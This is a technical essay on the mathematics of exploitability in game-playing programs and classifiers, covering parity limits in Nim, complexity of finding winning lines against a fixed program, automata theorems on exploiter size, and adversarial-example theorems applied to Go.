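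Ordinary networks are not restricted in this way, because one hidden layer can compute parity if thresholds can grow with the input length. The first unit switches on when at least one bit is 1, the second when at least two are, and so on up to n, and their outputs have the weights +1, −1, +1 and so on. With three 1s in the input, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. A hundred units can do this for 100 heaps. Riis's theorem is also about what a network can represent, not what training finds. Zhou and Riis found that AlphaZero-style agents get much worse at Nim as the board grows, but Riis leaves open how much of that failure the theorem explains.

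Even a network within the restricted model can play well if it also sees the previous position. Suppose it has just left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, whose exclusive-or is zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. Only that heap has changed, so the network can compute the new position's exclusive-or from 5 and 2 alone. In binary, these are 101 and 010, which give 111. The network can then test every heap at once and reduce the 4 to 3, which makes the exclusive-or zero again.

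In Riis's experiment with 20 heaps and a million training examples, ordinary networks learned to restore zero when given two consecutive positions but did poorly when given only one. Relying on the earlier position fails if that position was not zero. But if the game starts at zero and the network moves second, it can restore zero on every turn. It can therefore be unexploitable without being able to evaluate an arbitrary position, much like the player who copies moves in Node Kayles.

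Longer computation also avoids the limit. A network that reads one heap at a time can keep a running exclusive-or by repeating the same shallow step, but the number of steps grows with the number of heaps, so the theorem no longer applies. In another of Riis's constructions, the network has a separate policy for each binary digit and plays the position out to the end with each policy. Together, the results determine the exclusive-or. A limit on what a shallow network can compute in one pass therefore does not necessarily apply to a program that also searches.

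### The attacker's search

Finding a perfect move requires finding one that works against every reply, with a good answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the game. An attacker with a copy of a deterministic program has a simpler task. The program always gives the same replies to the same moves, so the attacker only needs to find one sequence of moves that wins.

If games have a polynomial maximum length and the program chooses each move in polynomial time, the attacker's problem is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed list of moves by playing it against the program. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, counting a pass, so each move fits in nine bits. A winning line with 150 moves by the attacker fits in 1,350 bits, or about 170 bytes. If the program randomises, one list is not enough, because the attacker needs a plan for each reply the program might choose.

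A solution that is easy to check can still be hard to find. Fortnow's example is a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known method of finding such a group is significantly faster than trying them all.

One can hide an exploit behind a problem of this sort. Suppose the player who copies moves in Node Kayles starts with a diagram of many separate pairs of connected points. Choosing either point removes the pair, so the opponent can use the choice to signal true or false. The program follows its copying policy, except that it resigns if the opponent's choices give a solution to a particular logic puzzle. If a solution exists, the program has the maximum exploitability of 2, but the only way to beat it is to solve the puzzle. Since the puzzle can encode any problem in NP, the attacker's problem is NP-complete, even with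 a full copy of the program's code.

This result separates the claim that exploits must exist from the claim about how much computation it takes to find them, but it doesn't show that they are hard to find in trained networks. NP-completeness, like EXPTIME-completeness, describes the worst case, and real game programs aren't built around logic puzzles. Errors in trained networks tend to be correlated, which makes them easier to find, and attackers have beaten KataGo with a practical amount of computation.

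If P equalled NP, an attacker could find a winning line in polynomial time whenever one existed. The attacker could run a fast test for whether a winning line exists after each possible first move, keep a move that passes and continue from there. The defender could also find, in polynomial time, network weights that survive every possible line of play, if any exist. Whether they exist is a question of the form "is there an x such that every y passes a quick test?", and if P equalled NP, a computer could answer such questions in polynomial time too.

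### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and what remains

P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time attack that works on every such program, but it would allow one that is only slightly slower. For sharper estimates, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables meets every condition in a list, with conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0.

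OpenAI refuted this in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial factor times

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The fraction multiplying n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions. The stronger version of the hypothesis, which concerns formulas with longer conditions, is also false.

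For the Node Kayles program, the hypothesis would have guaranteed that some puzzles with n variables take an attacker time exponential in n. It no longer provides that guarantee, but the improvement grows far too slowly to matter in practice. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is still 1 at 65,536 variables and falls to a half only at 2^256 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked through the algorithm's actual settings and found that it tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

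Attacks on real networks would gain even less. Fortnow points out that the algorithm brings nothing new for many other problems in NP, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A formula for a game against a neural network needs variables for the steps of the network's arithmetic. A network with 30 million weights that evaluates one position per move performs at least 4.5 billion multiplications in 150 moves. With one variable for each multiplication and a hidden constant of 1, the new algorithm's exponent would be about 4 billion, compared with at most 1,350 for trying every possible list of 150 moves.

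Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported, though Fortnow notes that they may still be true. The EXPTIME results for chess, checkers and Go never depended on that hypothesis. They rely on the time hierarchy theorem, which a faster algorithm for 3-SAT cannot contradict.

P versus NP remains open, and most experts still expect the two classes to differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the hypothesis fell, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. He thought that a proof could come at any time, while Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that any particular program is safe. That would require showing that finding a winning line against that program is hard, which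 a worst-case theorem about all programs cannot do.

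## Theorems on contests between players of limited size

For simple repeated games, game theorists have a fairly exact answer to how much larger an exploiter must be than its victim. An exploiter gains almost nothing against the best small player unless the exploiter is exponentially larger. The theorems assume that the smaller player makes the best possible use of its size and keeps its choice of strategy secret. A trained program that attackers can study meets neither condition, so the theorems don't show that large networks are safe.

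### Machines that play matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher gains a point if the choices agree and loses one if they differ. The value is 0 because each player can choose by flipping a fair coin, which the opponent can't predict. A player who must commit to a single fixed choice can guarantee only −1, since the opponent may guess it.

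A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of internal states, one of which is its starting state. Each state specifies a move, and a table gives the next state for each combination of the current state and the opponent's latest move. The machine's size is its number of states. For example, a machine with two states can play heads until the opponent first plays tails and then play tails forever.

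In the theorems, each player may pick its machine at random before the first round, but the machine is deterministic. When a machine with n states meets one with m states, only nm combinations of states are possible, so play must eventually repeat. The payoff is the average per round over the repeating part, so earlier losses don't count.

Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, a 1991 working paper published in a journal in 1993, proved two theorems about any repeated zero-sum game of this kind as n, the smaller player's number of states, grows.

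- If the larger player's size grows more slowly than exponentially in n, for instance as n² or n^100, the value of the repeated game tends to the value of a single round. In matching pennies it tends to 0, so the advantage of size vanishes.
- If the larger player has at least about e^(c·n·ln n) states, for a constant c that depends on the game, it can hold the smaller one to what a single fixed move would guarantee. In matching pennies that is −1, a loss in practically every round.

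### How the large machine catches its victim

The large machine works by elimination. Its designer lists every machine with n states and builds a component for each, also with n states. The component tracks the state of the machine it was built for and plays the best reply to that machine's next move. In matching pennies, a match then goes like this:

1. The large machine starts in the component for the first machine on the list. If that is its opponent, it predicts every move and wins every round.
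2. A wrong prediction rules the first machine out, and the large machine switches to another component.
3. The new component has to start in step with the opponent. Because both sides are deterministic, the designer can work out in advance which state each remaining candidate would have reached by then.
4. Each further mistake rules out at least one more candidate. The list is finite, so the mistakes eventually stop.

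In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) counts the candidate n-state machines for matching pennies, also called odds and evens. There are n possible starting states, n^n possible tables of next states for each of the opponent's two moves, and 2^n ways to assign moves to states, which gives n^(2n+1) · 2^n machines. The exploiter needs n states for each machine, or n^(2n+2) · 2^n states in total.

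Eliminating candidates one at a time can take a very large number of rounds. A player with unlimited memory can be much quicker if it always bets on the move that most of the machines consistent with the game so far would make next. Each lost bet eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the number of losses is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of machines. For n = 20, this bound is 197 losses. It grows roughly as n log n, and the same scale appears in a result for matches of limited length. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) cites the result that a large enough player can predict an n-state machine in almost every round if the match is much longer than n log n rounds. Neyman conjectured in 1997 that in much shorter matches even unlimited memory brings no lasting advantage.

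### How the small machine hides

The small player can toss a fair coin n times before the match, write down the results and repeat that list forever, whatever the opponent does. Repeating the list takes n states. Anyone who knows the list can beat it, so the player's only protection is that the opponent doesn't know which list it faces.

A larger opponent sees the whole list in the first n rounds and could exploit it from then on if it remembered the list. But remembering an arbitrary list of n coin tosses takes n bits, which requires 2^n states. An opponent with only m states must begin each repetition of the list in one of those m states. From any given state, its guesses over the next n rounds are no better than chance against a random list. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it gets at least 60% right is at most e^(−0.02n). The probability that it does so well from at least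 one of the m states is therefore at most m · e^(−0.02n).

With n = 1,000 and an opponent of a million states, this comes to about 0.2%. A thousandfold advantage in size therefore almost never lets the opponent win 60% of the rounds in the long run. If m is a polynomial in n, the exponential factor eventually overwhelms it, which is how Ben-Porath proves that the advantage vanishes. (In games other than matching pennies, the small player draws its list from the optimal mixed strategy for one round.)

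The protection is much weaker for very small machines. When n = 20 and the opponent has 400 states, the same reasoning shows only that the opponent has at most an 8% chance of guessing 18 or more of the 20 moves in each repetition.

### The threshold, with 20 states as an example

Neyman and Spencer narrowed the gap between "slower than exponential" and e^(c·n·ln n) by locating the size at which an exploiter can predict its victim almost perfectly, whatever the payoffs are. If one player has a options in each round and the other has b, the exploiter needs about min(a, b)^n states, which is 2^n for matching pennies. The result gives the exponential growth rate, which factors such as n² don't change.

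Their exploiter can win without identifying its victim. Against a victim with n states, it plays random blocks of moves, each lasting slightly more than n rounds, until one wins nearly every round. The victim must have returned to an earlier state during that block. If the exploiter correctly guesses where, it can repeat the moves between the two visits, and the victim will keep making the same losing replies. The exploiter needs nearly 2^n states to have enough blocks that one is likely to succeed.

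Even below the threshold, an exploiter with about 1.999^n states wins almost every round when n is large, though not all. The paper left open how much an exploiter with, say, 1.2^n states can gain.

Makarov asked for something stronger, a single deterministic machine that beats every n-state machine at odds and evens in all but finitely many rounds. Such a machine needs at least about 2^n states, because it must beat every victim that repeats a fixed list of n moves. Once the exploiter is winning every round, it must be going round a cycle of states that reproduces the victim's list. Two lists need separate cycles if neither is a shorter pattern repeated and they are not rotations of each other. For n = 20 there are 52,377 such lists, counting rotations as the same, and each needs at least 20 states, so the exploiter needs at least 1,047,540 states, just under 2^20.

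An exploiter whose number of states is 2^n times a polynomial in n can beat every victim with n states. It needs fewer states than Ben-Porath's construction because it only has to match the moves the victim makes while losing. As long as the exploiter keeps winning, the victim never uses the part of its table that covers what to do after a win. This leaves at most 2^(n+1) · n patterns to match. However, the exploiter no longer knows which state the victim is in when it switches patterns. Makarov therefore includes many copies of each pattern in random order and shows that at least one ordering beats every victim.

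For n = 20, the formulas give:

| Victim | States in the exploiter |
|---|---|
| One known machine | 20 are enough |
| One machine, known except for its starting state | 400 are enough |
| Any machine with 20 states | at least 1,047,540 |
| The same, by Makarov's construction | about 1.8 × 10^13 |
| The same, by Ben-Porath's construction | about 4.6 × 10^60 |

An exploiter therefore needs to be exponentially large only if it must beat every possible victim. Against a known victim, a machine of the same size is enough. Even hiding its starting state may not help the victim, since Makarov's calculations for machines with one to four states suggest that n states, not n², are still enough.

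### A minimax theorem for networks

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for neural networks rather than automata in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*. The usual minimax theorem fails if each side must pick one setting of the weights, so they asked when a single pair of networks can still be close to an equilibrium.

The main example is Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields and score for each one they win. A network plays it by turning a random number into an allocation of soldiers, so one fixed network amounts to a mixed strategy. If a player tosses a coin to decide which of two networks to use, its expected score is the average of their scores. The same is not true of averaging the networks' weights, because the payoff is not a convex function of the weights and the average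 of two good networks can be a terrible one. The theorem assumes the coin-toss property, along with limits on the size of the weights and on how fast the payoff can change. For networks that randomise, it also assumes ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise) and a single random number between 0 and 1 as input.

The proof first uses a sampling argument like Lipton and Young's to show that a mixture of K small networks is nearly optimal against all small networks, with K roughly proportional to the number of weights in each. It then constructs one larger network that imitates the mixture. This network divides the interval from 0 to 1 into K equal parts, one for each small network. If the random number falls in the seventh part, the network stretches that part to cover the whole interval and passes the result to its copy of the seventh small network. A few extra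 ReLU units switch off the other copies. A ReLU network cannot jump from one output to another, so the output is wrong in a thin strip near each boundary, and larger weights make the strip thinner.

"Approximate equilibrium" has a limited meaning here. For any margin ε, there are two networks with p weights each such that no *smaller* network can gain more than about ε against either of them. The proof allows the smaller networks

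(ε / 2D) · √( p / ln(4LR√p / ε) ) − 6

weights each, where D is the range of the payoffs, R is the limit on the size of the large network's weights and L is how fast the payoff can change with the weights. The defender's size therefore has to grow roughly with the square of the attacker's. That is a far better ratio than an exponential one, but it runs the other way, because here the defender is the larger player.

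Even for large networks, the guarantee covers only very small opponents. With payoffs between 0 and 1, ε = 0.05, R = 100 and L = 1, it makes a network with 30 million weights safe against opponents with 26 weights, and one with a trillion weights safe against opponents with about 5,200. The proof also requires the opponents' weights to be very small in magnitude. Real networks may be much safer than the theorem guarantees.

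One reason Gidel and colleagues give for restricting the theorem to weaker opponents is that this excludes strategies built like adversarial examples, such as StarCraft II unit positions so precise that they break an agent's vision system. The restriction is reasonable for modelling human opponents, but it also excludes the attacks that matter most to whether a network is exploitable. The value in the theorem is that of a game between small networks and their mixtures, which may differ from the value of the original game.

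### The best player of a given size and the trained one

Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting it, and models only the first. The players in the theorems can consider every machine within their size limit and choose the best distribution over them. Training instead follows one path through the possible weights, and may end at a network far worse than the best one of its size.

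*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that when two players take turns adjusting their weights by gradient steps, two-layer networks with suitable random starting weights reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability. The payoff must be strongly curved in each network's outputs, and a plain win-or-loss payoff lacks this curvature unless one adds a penalty term. The networks must also be very wide, with a width that grows with the cube of the number of training examples. The equilibrium is for a game defined on that fixed set of examples, and no such set could contain all the positions of Go.

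Gidel and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging than their theorem, although it covers only a very small game. They trained small networks on a smoothed version of Blotto with three battlefields, using 16 random inputs where the theorem allows one. Over 40 training runs, an approximate best response could gain less against the networks as training went on. The networks learned not to split their forces evenly or put everything on one battlefield, since an opponent can beat either strategy by concentrating on two battlefields.

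The games in the automata theorems are smaller still. Each round of matching pennies offers two moves and has no position to judge, and the perfect strategy is known. A program with a random number generator can carry it out with a single state. The small machine's only difficulty is producing unpredictable moves without fresh randomness. In Go, the difficulty is knowing which moves are good, so a secret list of random moves would lose to a beginner despite being hard to predict. I would therefore not read Ben-Porath's result as evidence that a large Go network is nearly unexploitable. It does refute the general claim that an opponent whose size grows as some fixed power of its victim's must always keep an advantage.

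The number of states is also a poor measure of a network's size. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) compares automata with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. With a fixed set of input symbols, the automata that are hardest to represent need a number of neurons proportional to the square root of their number of states. But an automaton that remembers only the last 20 moves of matching pennies has about a million states, and a network can store the same information in about 20 neurons.

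The exploiter's memory looks much smaller when measured in bits instead of states. Ben-Porath's machine for n = 20 has 4.6 × 10^60 states, but a computer can record the machine's current state in 202 bits. About 197 of those bits identify the victim, and the rest record the victim's current state. By the same count, an exploiter for every deterministic network with 30 million 16-bit weights would need roughly 60 megabytes to identify its victim, plus room for the victim's own memory. The main obstacle is computation, since taking a vote among 2^(4.8 × 10^8) candidate networks is impossible. The theorems do not account for this computation or for the computation spent on training either player.

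### Why cheap attackers do not contradict the theorems

Attackers have beaten KataGo after far less training than KataGo itself received. This does not contradict Ben-Porath's theorem, because KataGo is not the best player of its size, it was not drawn secretly from an optimal mix, and Go is not the kind of game the theorem covers. The attackers trained against one frozen network, so their result corresponds to the first row of the table, not the rows about every possible victim.

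An exploiter can be much smaller than its victim. For example, a matching-pennies machine with a million states might repeat a secret random list, but play heads forever once its opponent has played tails three times in a row. An exploiter with four states beats it by playing tails three times and then heads forever. The victim's other states don't protect it, because the exploiter never has to deal with them. The KataGo attack by Wang and colleagues likewise works by provoking serious blunders.

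A best response to a fixed opponent can often be computed in polynomial time. According to *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, this is possible when the player knows the opponents' automata and the number of players is fixed. The player may not need to know an opponent's automaton in advance, since *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) cites a polynomial-time method for learning nearly optimal play against any finite automaton, including one whose state changes are partly random.

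*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that efficient algorithms exist for learning to beat a victim whose move depends only on the current position. If the victim's moves can depend on the whole history, the problem can be as hard as learning parity with noise, which means working out which bits determine a parity when some of the answers are wrong. A frozen Go program that treats each position afresh is the first kind of victim. But "efficient" here means polynomial in the number of positions, which is still far too slow for Go. An attacker with realistic resources has to rely on mistakes that the victim repeats across many positions.

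## Theorems that adversarial examples are unavoidable, and whether they apply to games

The geometric argument comes from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Several theorems show that, under certain conditions, every classifier has this weakness, whatever its size or training. Photographs do not meet those conditions well, and board games differ from the theorems' setting in other ways. A player can also spend a whole game working towards a position that the program misjudges, which the theorems do not account for.

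### How small changes fool an image classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023), an 18-layer network trained on over a million photographs correctly recognises a golden retriever, but labels the picture a cabbage butterfly after a change invisible to the human eye.

A network receives a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker with access to the network's weights can compute how the score for the right label responds to each number, move every number a little in the direction that lowers the score, and repeat. Suppose that changing any number raises or lowers the score by the same amount. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 0.01 in the harmful direction then lowers the score by about 31. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the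 score by only about 0.55. This is why a network can classify a picture correctly despite visible random noise and still fail when an attacker adds a much fainter computed pattern.

Researchers first demonstrated such attacks in 2013, and stronger attacks soon broke most of the proposed defences. Adversarial training, one of the few to hold up, creates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The repeated failures led several groups to ask whether a complete defence is possible.

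### Why most points lie near a boundary

The simplest theorem is about points on a sphere. Take all points at distance 1 from the centre in n dimensions, and measure distances along the surface. The northern hemisphere covers half of the sphere. Now add every point within 0.1 of it, a strip just under six degrees of latitude wide. On an ordinary sphere, where n = 3, coverage rises from 50% to 55%. When n = 1,001, it rises to at least 99.6%. The general bound is

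share within ε of the hemisphere ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

The squares of the n coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. In 1,001 dimensions that is about 0.03, so almost all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

The isoperimetric inequality extends this to other shapes. Among all sets that cover at least half of the sphere, none grows less than a hemisphere when one adds every point within ε. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turn this into a statement about classifiers:

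1. A classifier divides the sphere into regions, one for each label. Choose a label whose region covers at most half of the sphere.
2. Everything outside that region covers at least half. The points within ε of the outside therefore cover at least 1 − δ of the sphere, where δ = √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).
3. A point is safe only if it lies inside the region and more than ε from its edge, so the safe points cover at most δ.
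4. Real examples of a class may cluster. If their density is nowhere more than V times that of an even spread, a random example is safe with probability at most Vδ.

So with probability at least 1 − Vδ, a random example of the class either is already mislabeled or lies within ε of a point with a different label. The proof does not use the number of parameters or the training method.

The theorem still gives a useful guarantee when the data are moderately clustered, but not when the clustering, measured by V, grows exponentially with the dimension. In 1,001 dimensions, raising V from 1 to 1,000 makes little difference, since ε = 0.15 is still enough to reach 99% of examples. If V is 2^1001, the same guarantee needs ε = 1.18, which is a large change because two random points on the sphere are only about 1.57 apart.

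### Theorems that start from mistakes

In their theorem, Shafahi and colleagues count a nearby point as adversarial if the classifier gives it a different label, even if that label is correct. A perfect classifier also has such points, near the boundaries between the true classes. Other theorems concern the distance to the nearest mistake. They assume that the classifier makes mistakes with positive probability, so they do not apply to a perfect classifier.

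Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. One network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points and then labelled 20 million random test points without a mistake. A search that moved along the inner sphere in small steps still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

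They also proved a limit for any classifier on this task. If a classifier in n dimensions mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about z/√n, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and those with a measurable error rate came close to the limit.

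The limit doesn't apply to a network that makes no mistakes, and one of the designs could achieve that. A network with a single layer of squaring units, which suits the task, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data. Trained on only a million examples, it got 325 of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary wrong, although its estimated error rate was about 10^(−20). When training continued from a perfect solution, mistakes reappeared within 1,000 steps, and the worst case deteriorated even as the average loss kept improving.

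In a related experiment in 2,000 dimensions, a squaring network had half the size needed for perfect classification. Its estimated error rates were 10^(−21) on the inner sphere and 10^(−9) on the outer. Random testing may therefore never reveal that a network is too small to be perfect.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalises the argument from spheres to every concentrated space. Let α(b) be the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a set covering at least half of it. If a classifier's probability of error is greater than α(b), then more than half of the space lies within b of a point it misclassifies.

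To see why, suppose instead that the points farther than b from every mistake cover at least half the space. Expanding that set by b would cover at least 1 − α(b), leaving out less than e. Since the mistakes have probability e, the expanded set would contain at least one of them. That mistake would then lie within b of a point that is farther than b from every mistake, which is a contradiction. So the points within b of a mistake cover more than half the space, and a second expansion reaches nearly all of it. When an input consists of n independent parts, the total distance of the two expansions is on the order of √n changed parts.

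*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that natural images come from a smooth function of d independent Gaussian variables. If the function stretches distances by at most a factor L, and no label covers more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images are within a distance of 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, this distance is 2, while the typical length of an image is about 100. Two classifiers that agree on almost all images also share many of these adversarial examples.

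The theorem also applies to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a function that is both smooth and high-dimensional.

All these results assume that the data distribution spreads over many dimensions and that the attacker can change an input only within a set distance. How well they explain the behaviour of real classifiers depends mainly on whether real data are spread out enough.

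### How concentrated real images are

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched image collections for sets of images that grow as little as possible when you add every image within an attacker's reach. A classifier whose mistakes formed such a set would be about as robust as any classifier with the same error rate could be.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they allowed the attacker to change each number in an image by up to 8/255. They found a set that held 5.94% of the test images and grew to only 18.13% when they added the images that such changes could move into it. The table compares similar sets with networks trained to be robust. MNIST, which appears in the table, is a collection of handwritten digits.

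| Images and permitted change | Best set found, before and after expansion | Trained network, errors without and with attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |
| MNIST, 0.3 per number | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| MNIST, total length 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |

Concentration could account for most of the vulnerability in the second row, but not in the other two. It may account for even less than the table suggests, because the search could have missed sets that grow more slowly. The measurements show only that the geometry of the data permits a classifier whose mistakes form a slow-growing set, not that training could produce one.

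The number of pixels is also a poor guide to the dimension that matters. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the length of the change needed to fool every possible classifier. The images' length as vectors also doubles, so the extra dimensions don't change the limit relative to that length.

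They then compared images of digits, enlarged to 3,136 numbers each, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each. The photographs were far more vulnerable, which they attribute to the photographs' greater variety. Higham likewise suggests estimating the intrinsic dimension of the data, which may be much lower than the number of pixels, and reducing it if necessary.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumption at higher resolutions. They use a version of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for images whose n numbers lie between 0 and 1. If γ is the mean squared change per number and U is the highest density of a class, a random example is mislabelled or has an adversarial example with probability at least

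1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

For a fixed U, this tends to 1 as n grows. But a class confined to a volume of e^(−λn) has a U of at least e^(λn), so the bound is useful in high dimensions only if πγ is greater than λ.

For photographs of vegetable seeds, the researchers estimated an average λ of 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. The higher value would require γ to exceed 0.93, on a scale where turning a black picture completely white is 1. Successful attacks typically need a γ between 10^(−6) and 10^(−4). The estimates are rough because the researchers had only 300 original photographs of each kind of seed and generated altered copies to reach 30,000. But even a large error in λ would not explain a difference of four orders of magnitude.

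Higher resolution still made real networks easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures, using four designs, four training or defence methods and four resolutions. For each collection and resolution, they took the most robust network and measured the γ needed to fool it on 90% of the images it normally got right. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, this γ fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. The theorems do not explain the fall, because their assumptions do not hold for these images. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

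### How large a robust classifier must be

Other theorems link robustness to the number of parameters, which brings them closer to the persistence claim. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network that fits noisy labels on n training examples of d numbers each. Fitting the labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly, so that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output, takes about nd. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million.

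Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. The proof compares the number of functions the network can express with the chance that a given one fits the noisy labels. On a concentrated distribution, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. Its chance of following the noise in n independent labels is therefore roughly e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters of limited precision can express roughly e^p functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². These estimates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

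The factor d comes from the assumption of concentration. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops that assumption, and the lower bound on L falls from about √(nd/p) to about √(n/p), which no longer rules out a smooth fit with about n parameters. The paper also proves that L must be at least on the order of n^(1/d) for any function that fits the examples, so if n grows fast enough compared with e^d, no network of any size can fit them smoothly.

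The law gives only a necessary size, and it covers only the training examples. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) shows that on the order of Nd parameters are enough for robustness on N training examples. For robustness on new inputs, some tasks require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the exponent depends on k instead.

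This is a worst-case result, like the EXPTIME theorem for Go, and many high-dimensional tasks are much easier. In the concentric spheres task, for example, a network with 500 squaring units and about 250,000 parameters can place its boundary at radius 1.15, halfway between the two spheres, so no change shorter than 0.15 can make it misclassify a point on either one.

In practice, larger networks and more data have made image classifiers more robust, but slowly. The CIFAR-10 network in the table resisted attack on 47% of the test images. In a 2024 scaling study, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to about 74% with a much larger network and synthetic training images. Its error rates, about 6% on unaltered images and 26% under attack, are much nearer than the earlier network's to the 5.94% and 18.13% that the geometry of CIFAR-10 is known to permit. The study's fitted curves for accuracy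 under attack levelled off near 90%. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, some of which no longer matched their labels.

In the 2026 resolution experiments, adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of image collection and resolution. For ResNet-50, a standard design, it multiplied the γ needed on food photographs at 400 × 400 pixels by 33. An attacker could still fool that network on 90% of the images by changing each number by about 0.75% of its range.

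### A Go board as 361 independent points

To apply these theorems to Go, suppose that each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white at random, independently of the others, and that a program misjudges one such board in a thousand. The natural distance is the Hamming distance, the number of points at which two boards differ. For this setting, Mahloujifar and colleagues cite a bound by the mathematician Michel Talagrand. The share of boards within b changed points of a misjudged board is at least

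1 − e^(−b²/361) / 0.001

For this to equal 99%, e^(−b²/361) must be 0.00001. That gives b² = 361 × 11.5 and b ≈ 64.5.

The guarantee is weak. Changing 64 points alters 18% of the board, and two boards drawn at random differ at only about 241 points. A better proof could not lower the 64 by much. If the program misjudged exactly the boards with the most black stones, each misjudged board would have about 148 or more black stones. One board in a hundred has fewer than about 100, so getting from 99% of boards to a misjudged one would take up to about 49 changes.

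Making the mistakes a thousand times rarer raises the distance only from 64 points to about 82. The distance also grows with the board's width, not its area, so a 100 × 100 board needs about 339 changes, or 3.4% of its points. The geometric argument is therefore stronger for ever larger boards than for the standard one.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

The points of a real position are not filled independently. Most random arrangements are illegal, and positions that arise in play have connected groups, contested borders and similar numbers of black and white stones. If they cluster as tightly as photographs do, the bound could become vacuous for the same reason. One could check this by adapting the method Mahloujifar and colleagues used on images, searching a collection of game positions for sets that grow slowly when positions a few stones away are added.

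*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) removes one obstacle of this kind by extending Bubeck and Sellke's law to data in which each example depends on the one before, as successive positions in a game do. But smoothness is the wrong goal for a program that judges Go positions. An imperceptible change to a picture of a dog leaves it a picture of a dog, whereas adding one stone to a Go board can decide which of two groups lives, so a program whose judgement barely changed with a single stone would often be wrong.

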